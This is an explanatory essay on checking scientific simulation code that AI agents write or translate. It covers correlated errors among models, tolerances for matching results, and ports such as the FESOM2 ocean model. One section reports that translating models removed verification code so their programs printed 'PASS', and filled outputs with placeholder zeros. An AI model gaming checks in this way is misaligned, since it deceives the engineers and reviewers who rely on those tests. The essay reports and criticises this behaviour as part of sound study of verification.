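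In one run, Fable wrote a program for rubber-like materials that matched an exact solution almost perfectly. That solution stretched the whole object uniformly, so faulty code could pass as easily as it could on the straight-line test for the mug code. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable fixed one mistake, which left four failures. Astra then moved the entire boundary sideways by the same amount, which should move the interior by that amount too. The interior point ended up in the wrong place, which led Fable to find a second mistake. The third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the study's own check.

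Hamdi and colleagues didn't run Astra or Fable as single agents, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from having a second agent. Some of it may have come from being able to run and revise code, which alone raised Claude Opus 5's chance of three successes by 11 percentage points.

Testers approved 170 programs across the two pairings, and 16 of them were wrong. Fifteen of the 16 involved the Specht triangle, either its basic functions or the plate problem, which uses those functions and comes with no supplied code. Fable and Astra had both written working tests for the basic functions every time in the earlier part of the study, but as testers they approved eight wrong versions out of ten. The faulty programs prepared for the benchmark were evidently easier to catch than the coders' real mistakes.

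Nearly all the models got the same element wrong, which suggests that most of them share a gap in knowledge. Switching from one model to another would probably not fill that gap.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced a similar problem with human programmers in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions are run, and the answer most of them give is used. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two particular versions will fail together only once in a million cases.

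Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed in those million tests, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

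In Knight and Leveson's experiment, at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs, and they saw no sign that the specification was to blame. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, so the comparisons gave different answers in borderline cases.

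Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy. The two researchers had originally concluded only that the technique may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and they pointed out that they had studied just one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It asked each of 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Qwen models, to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those passed all of the next million tests. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected.

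Most of the shared failures came from the step where the program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5. Different models made this mistake in all three languages.

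Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting works well against unusual mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that most of the group shares.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern when they tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. Most of the models were small or fairly old, such as GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, so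 it is a poor substitute for using a different model. The programs were also more likely to fail together on extreme inputs, which ordinary tests tend to leave out.

### Whether one AI can check another

Using a different company's model as the checker is better than using the same model twice, but the benefit may be limited. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. In a second set, with 349 models and more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

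Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because two good models that agreed on the right answer would both be marked wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found nearly the opposite for code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. However, Kim's study compared which wrong answers the models chose, while Nogueira's compared which tests their programs failed. It is therefore uncertain whether better models will be better or worse at checking one another.

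Shared errors also inflate the scores an AI judge gives. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company.

Suppose a coding agent writes 100 routines and gets 10 wrong, and a second agent catches nine out of ten mistakes. If the two agents' errors are independent, one wrong routine remains. If three of the ten come from a misunderstanding that both agents share, the second agent misses all three and an average of 0.7 of the other seven, so nearly four remain. Developers who assumed the errors were independent would expect only one.

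Disagreement between two AI systems is therefore much more useful than agreement, since programs that agree may both be wrong. If their answers differ, at least one must be wrong, and someone can find out why, as happened with the piping code in 1979. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an extreme example of shared error from outside programming. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

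A more independent check of simulation code would compare its output with an answer that no AI model produced, such as a published exact solution, a measurement or a manufactured solution derived with symbolic algebra.

Human reviewers could also check the code, but none of these studies measured how often people and models miss the same mistakes. The two missile experiments suggest some overlap. In 2026, programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro compared angles in a way that was correct in exact arithmetic but failed in borderline cases, much as the four students' programs had 40 years earlier. A direct test would be to give experienced engineers the 16 wrong programs that Fable and Astra approved and count how many the engineers reject.

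## Whether a translated code keeps the standing of the original

Checking new simulation code requires trustworthy answers to compare it with. For a translation, the old program can supply as many as the engineer has time to compute, all produced without a language model. Suppose the mug factory's heat code is in Fortran and has been compared with real mugs for years, and a coding agent rewrites it in C++. The engineer can run both programs on the same input files, but matching results may not be enough to carry over the old program's qualification to the new one.

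Whether that is justified depends on how close the match is and which inputs the engineer compared.

### What counts as a match

The strictest standard requires the translated code to produce exactly the same bits as the original. Even a correct translation often can't meet it, because computers round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result.

A computer that keeps four significant digits can get two different answers for 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4, depending on the order in which it adds the numbers. Working from left to right, it gets 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and it loses the second 0.4 in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Most of them get 0.6000000000000001 for 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 when they add from left to right, and 0.6 when they add the last two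 numbers first.

A new compiler may change the order of additions, and so may a graphics processor, which adds many numbers in parallel. In some parallel programs, the order changes from one run to the next. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, note that the resulting differences can accumulate in calculations that repeat the same steps many times. The survey *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) adds that these differences make debugging and checking results harder.

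The engineer therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference to accept. In the four-digit example it has to be at least 1, since both answers are legitimate. But a translation that left out one of the 0.4s would give 1,000, which matches the left-to-right answer exactly, and would pass.

*Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code* (2026) describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. A difference in bits doesn't prove a mistake, but developers can't ignore it, because small differences in a weather model may build up until they change which branch of the program runs.

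In a chaotic system such as the weather, even a generous tolerance eventually fails, because two correct runs that differ in the last digit will come to predict different weather for the same day. The runs still produce the same climate, so developers compare statistics instead. In ensemble consistency testing, which *HECT* (2020) explains, they run the trusted program many times from slightly different starting conditions and check whether the new program's results fall within the spread.

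The US National Center for Atmospheric Research used such a test when it moved a climate model to a new supercomputer, according to *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018). A failed test doesn't show where the problem is. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) explains that passing shows only that the new results are statistically indistinguishable from the old ones, not that they are correct.

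| Standard | Where it works | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Same arithmetic in the same order | Those that don't affect the outputs compared |
| Agreement within a tolerance | Single routines and short runs | Those with effects smaller than the tolerance |
| Agreement in statistics | Long runs of chaotic systems | Those with effects smaller than the natural variation |

### The FESOM2 ocean model

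*An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of a large code translation by a language model. Specialists at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute wanted a version of FESOM2, a model of the world's oceans and sea ice, that would run on graphics processors. They directed Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, as it translated about 74,000 lines of Fortran.

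The agent first translated the Fortran into C, then turned the C into C++ that uses Kokkos, the tool Los Alamos scientists are using to adapt their weapons codes. Translating into C first separated arithmetic mistakes, which could arise in the first stage, from mistakes in how the work runs in parallel, which could arise in the second. It also fixed one set of FESOM2's many options, because the agent had often guessed wrongly which ones were active.

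The team's most important rule was to translate line by line and never simplify or improve anything. The Fortran already ran reliably, so any difference in behaviour had to be a mistake in the translation. An earlier attempt by Koldunov had failed because of small "improvements", such as replacing a lookup table with a formula. Each gave plausible output and took weeks to track down. Another rule required the agent to quote the file, line and value whenever it described how the Fortran used a constant.

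The team used a different standard of agreement at each stage:

| What they tested | What they compared it with | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| C program over five simulated years | Original Fortran | Similar long-term statistics |
| Each C++ routine on ordinary processors | Its C version, run on the same data | A difference of exactly zero |
| Whole C++ model over one simulated year on ordinary processors | C program | Identical bytes |
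| C++ model on graphics processors, for 20 time steps | C++ on ordinary processors | Within a set limit for each variable |
| C++ model on graphics processors over longer runs | C program and original Fortran | Similar statistics |

The routine-by-routine check is strong. If the agent had doubled a coefficient in the C++, the routine's output would have immediately differed from that of its C version. The check would miss a mistake that was already in the C, because both versions would contain it. The comparison with the Fortran, which is a looser test, has to catch such mistakes.

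On that test, the five-year average sea-surface temperatures differed by 0.006 °C (root mean square), and the deep ocean showed no drift. Sea-ice velocity matched least well, with a correlation of about 0.92. Natural variation may explain some of that gap, but a remaining mistake could also contribute. Koldunov and colleagues compared the C program with one matching Fortran run. Several Fortran runs with slightly different starting conditions would have shown how much variation to expect.

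#### Mistakes that passed the early tests

The most serious mistake was in a constant that keeps the time-stepping method stable. It was 0.1 in the Fortran but 0.000000001 in the C. Short tests did not reveal the error, but with the longer time step used for real work, the simulation became unstable in the central Arctic after about 110 simulated days. A comment in the code gave the wrong value, which delayed the discovery by several working sessions and led to the rule about quoting constants.

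Several mistakes came from dividing the ocean among processors. Each processor keeps copies of its neighbours' edge points, and some translated loops failed to update those copies. The model worked on one processor but went wrong on certain numbers of processors. One such mistake did no serious harm with a time step of 500 seconds but made the model unstable at 1,800 seconds.

In another kind of mistake, the new program set aside memory for a quantity but never calculated it, so it stayed at zero. The comparison still passed because the reference also left it empty at that point in the work. The mistake became visible only when a later part of the program needed the value, so even bit-for-bit agreement is weak evidence about a part of the program that isn't yet in use.

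The tests usually narrowed down where a problem was, but people who knew the ocean model had to recognise the subtler errors in the physics. Similarly, human review found the missing tritium term at Idaho.

#### What the port covers

Koldunov and colleagues call their work "a strong worked example rather than … a controlled experiment". They translated one model, with one team and one main AI assistant. They recorded changes on ten days for the C version and seven for the C++ version. That is very quick for a model of this size, but there is no comparable manual port to measure it against.

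The port also covers only one configuration. The full FESOM2 package has about 269,000 lines, including ocean chemistry and links to atmospheric models, and most of it is not in the port. The port cannot fully replace the Fortran until it can save and restart runs and supports several missing physics options. Users who relied on the old model with different options could not transfer that experience to the port.

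### From short programs to working models

A year earlier, Ranasinghe and colleagues at Los Alamos tested open-weight language models such as Llama 3.1 on much smaller programs. They used 344 short Fortran programs that already had human translations into C++, and ran each through the models many times because the answers varied. They measured how many translations compiled and how similar the outputs were. Larger models generally did better, but all made errors, and the researchers concluded that a person still had to be involved.

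The comparison rounded numbers to four decimal places. This avoids penalising a program for printing 0.0 instead of 0.00000000, but it also treats 0.00001 and 0.00004 as equal, so a result for a small physical quantity could be four times too large and still count as a perfect match.

Gupta, Kamalakkannan and colleagues (2025), in *From Legacy Fortran to Portable Kokkos*, gave a group of agents at Los Alamos five standard numerical routines of 129 to 230 lines each. With GPT-5 and o4-mini-high, the agents translated all five into working Kokkos programs for a few dollars. With Llama 4 Maverick, they didn't finish the full process for any of them. The agents compared the output of four translations with that of the Fortran, within a tolerance, at several problem sizes. For the fifth, which uses random numbers, they checked only that the output was not zero. Comparing the averages and spread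 of the results would have been a much better test.

#### Land and atmosphere in 2026

In *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks*, Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine (2026) used LLM agents to translate a 19,000-line Fortran model of how plants exchange heat, water and carbon with the air. The new version is in JAX, a Python system that can calculate how the results depend on each input. The tests required each module to match the Fortran to within one part in 10,000. That tolerance is far looser than rounding requires, so a module with an error in the sixth digit of a constant could easily pass.

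Putting the modules together revealed mistakes that the separate tests had missed, such as arrays whose shapes or numbering did not match. The researchers fixed these and compared the finished model with the Fortran original over 31 days at one walnut orchard in May 2007. Good agreement there is little evidence of how well the model handles snow or frozen soil.

Another coding agent moved the atmospheric model NICAM from Fortran to Kokkos. According to *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026), the physics routines passed their unit tests, but a full run then showed a consistent error in the heat radiation reaching the ground. The port had left out a calculation that no unit test covered. The team later compared ten-day runs of the finished port with the spread of the original's results.

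*CLM-JAX v3.2.46* (2026) applies a stricter version of this idea to a JAX translation of the Community Land Model. Its developers changed the starting values of the original by about one part in 100 trillion, ran it several times and measured how far the runs drifted apart over five years. They then compared the translation's error with that drift for 32 variables. During development, every mistake they found had raised the error well above the drift. That is encouraging, but mistakes too small to raise the error that far would probably have gone unnoticed.

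#### Setting the tolerance with compilers

In *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX*, Linck, Dennis and colleagues (2026) found a good way to choose a tolerance for a single routine. They took a simple model of how cloud droplets turn into rain and compiled the original Fortran in 22 ways, using compilers from four suppliers and various settings. The source code and input data were the same each time, but the builds gave 15 different sets of results.

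For each output, they found the largest difference between any two builds. A translation passed if it differed from the original by no more than that:

largest difference between translation and original ≤ largest difference between any two builds

For potential temperature, a temperature adjusted for air pressure, two builds differed by up to 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ degrees. The worst of four AI translations differed from the original by 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, about half as much. All four translations passed for all six outputs. Water vapour came closest to failing, at 87% of the allowed difference.

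The researchers measured this tolerance instead of guessing it, and it is much tighter than one part in 10,000. It still depends on the choice of builds, because adding a compiler setting with less accurate arithmetic can only loosen it. Linck and colleagues also note that their limits apply to one set of inputs, one call of the routine and one machine. Branches that run only for special values need their own tests. For example, the faulty version of the rounding function in ForTress, the rule-based translator that Dai and colleagues built, went wrong only on numbers exactly halfway between two integers.

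### Translations that ran but failed a stricter check

All these projects compared their numbers with the original's in some way, but automated translation systems often use a weaker test. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) studied 30 short programs written for graphics processors and other parallel hardware. Two AI systems, each using three open-weight models, translated the programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of writing parallel code, and produced 999 outputs to check.

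The first check accepted a translation if it compiled, ran without crashing and did not print a word such as "FAIL". About 700 translations passed. A language model then read the original source and the results of each run, applied stricter rules, and rejected 117 of these, about one in six.

| Main problem | Number of outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder in place of the real calculation | 31 | The program filled its output with zeros |
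| Wrong numbers | 28 | An image had the largest possible error in each colour |
| Missing verification | 25 | The program printed "PASS" after the model had removed the comparison with a reference |
| Wrong parameter | 12 | The code always used 0.3, although the test specified 0.001 |
| Wrong indexing or use of memory | 9 | The program ignored one dimension of the data |
| Other problems | 12 | The main calculation never ran |

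Comparing the outputs with the original's would have caught many of these failures, especially the files of zeros. The result therefore mainly shows the risk of accepting a translation just because it runs. The missing verifications are more worrying, because the models removed checks that the original programs contained. A laboratory should keep its comparison code where the translating agent can't edit it.

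The figure of 117 is uncertain because the judge was a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also one of the three translators. It may have missed mistakes that it shared with the translators, as Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors suggests, or rejected some good programs. Shen and colleagues suggest that people examine the lowest-confidence verdicts, but do not report having done so. They also report that the judge never accepted a program that the first check had rejected, but this is weaker evidence of its reliability than it seems, because its instructions told it to treat any explicit failure message as final.

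### The case for carrying over the old code's standing

Close agreement does let an engineer reuse some of the old evidence. Suppose the Fortran heat code predicted the times for a set of test mugs to within 0.5 seconds, and the C++ version agrees with the Fortran to within 0.01 seconds on the same mugs. The C++ predictions must then be within 0.51 seconds of the measurements, whoever wrote the program, so nobody needs to heat the mugs again.

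Comparing a translated code and its original against past experiments is valuable where those experiments are expensive or impossible to repeat. A weapons laboratory could run both codes on the same historical nuclear tests and see whether the translation matched the results as closely as the original did. People who judge code by its behaviour would find this persuasive, and the comparison doesn't depend on software tests written by the AI agent.

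The argument holds only for the cases the engineer compared. Extending it to similar mugs is reasonable, but extending it to a fire door, or to options that nobody ran in both programs, is much less so. The old code's reputation may be based on thousands of calculations by hundreds of users, and a test suite usually covers only a small part of that use.

### Why agreement may not be enough

A faithful translation also copies the original's mistakes. A perfect translation of the 1970s piping code would have cancelled earthquake loads in the same way. Comparing the two programs would not have exposed the fault, as an independent check did, because both would have used the same method.

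Copying a mistake can still be the right first step. Suppose the old heat code has the doubled coefficient, and engineers have compensated by using half the true α for their clay. If an agent corrected the coefficient during translation without telling anyone, the new program would give the wrong times with the existing input files. It is safer to copy the mistake, confirm that the two programs agree, and then correct the coefficient and α together as a separate change.

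The FESOM2 team treated oddities in the Fortran similarly. For example, results at a few coastal points depend slightly on how the program divides the ocean among processors. The team accepted this as the original's normal behaviour and did not try to fix it in the port.

Loss of understanding is harder to measure. Developers who translate a code by hand have to work through every routine, and may learn why an odd-looking line is there. When an agent does the work, a laboratory can end up with tens of thousands of lines that match the original but nobody on staff could safely change. Koldunov and colleagues reviewed plans and changes during the work, but their study didn't test how well anyone understood the finished program. Leaving the code in Fortran also has a similar risk, because fewer programmers can read it each year. A translation into a familiar language might help new staff if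 they study it.

### Retesting under quality assurance rules

The quality assurance rules covered earlier do not automatically credit a translation with the original's record. NQA-1 calls for suitable retesting after every change, and a complete translation changes every line, so the strictest reading would require repeating all the acceptance tests. But the word "suitable" lets the organisation decide how much retesting is enough.

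The Department of Energy's software guide supports the same conclusion, because its allowance for old codes does not extend to later modifications. A site that had accepted its Fortran code under that allowance would find it hard to argue that the allowance also covered a new C++ program.

Running the old program is an obvious way to do the repeat calculation that NQA-1 accepts as design verification. If the results match, that is good evidence that the translation is faithful, but much weaker evidence that the design is right, because the new program takes its equations and numerical method from the old one. Testing the new program against manufactured solutions would help, and would take fairly little work if the laboratory already had such tests for the original.

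For reactor cooling codes, even a small difference after translation could have regulatory consequences. If a translated code predicted a cladding temperature 10 °F higher or lower than the original, the difference would presumably count towards the 50 °F total that triggers a 30-day report. The operator would also have to explain the difference, which requires a working copy of the old program and someone who can still read it.
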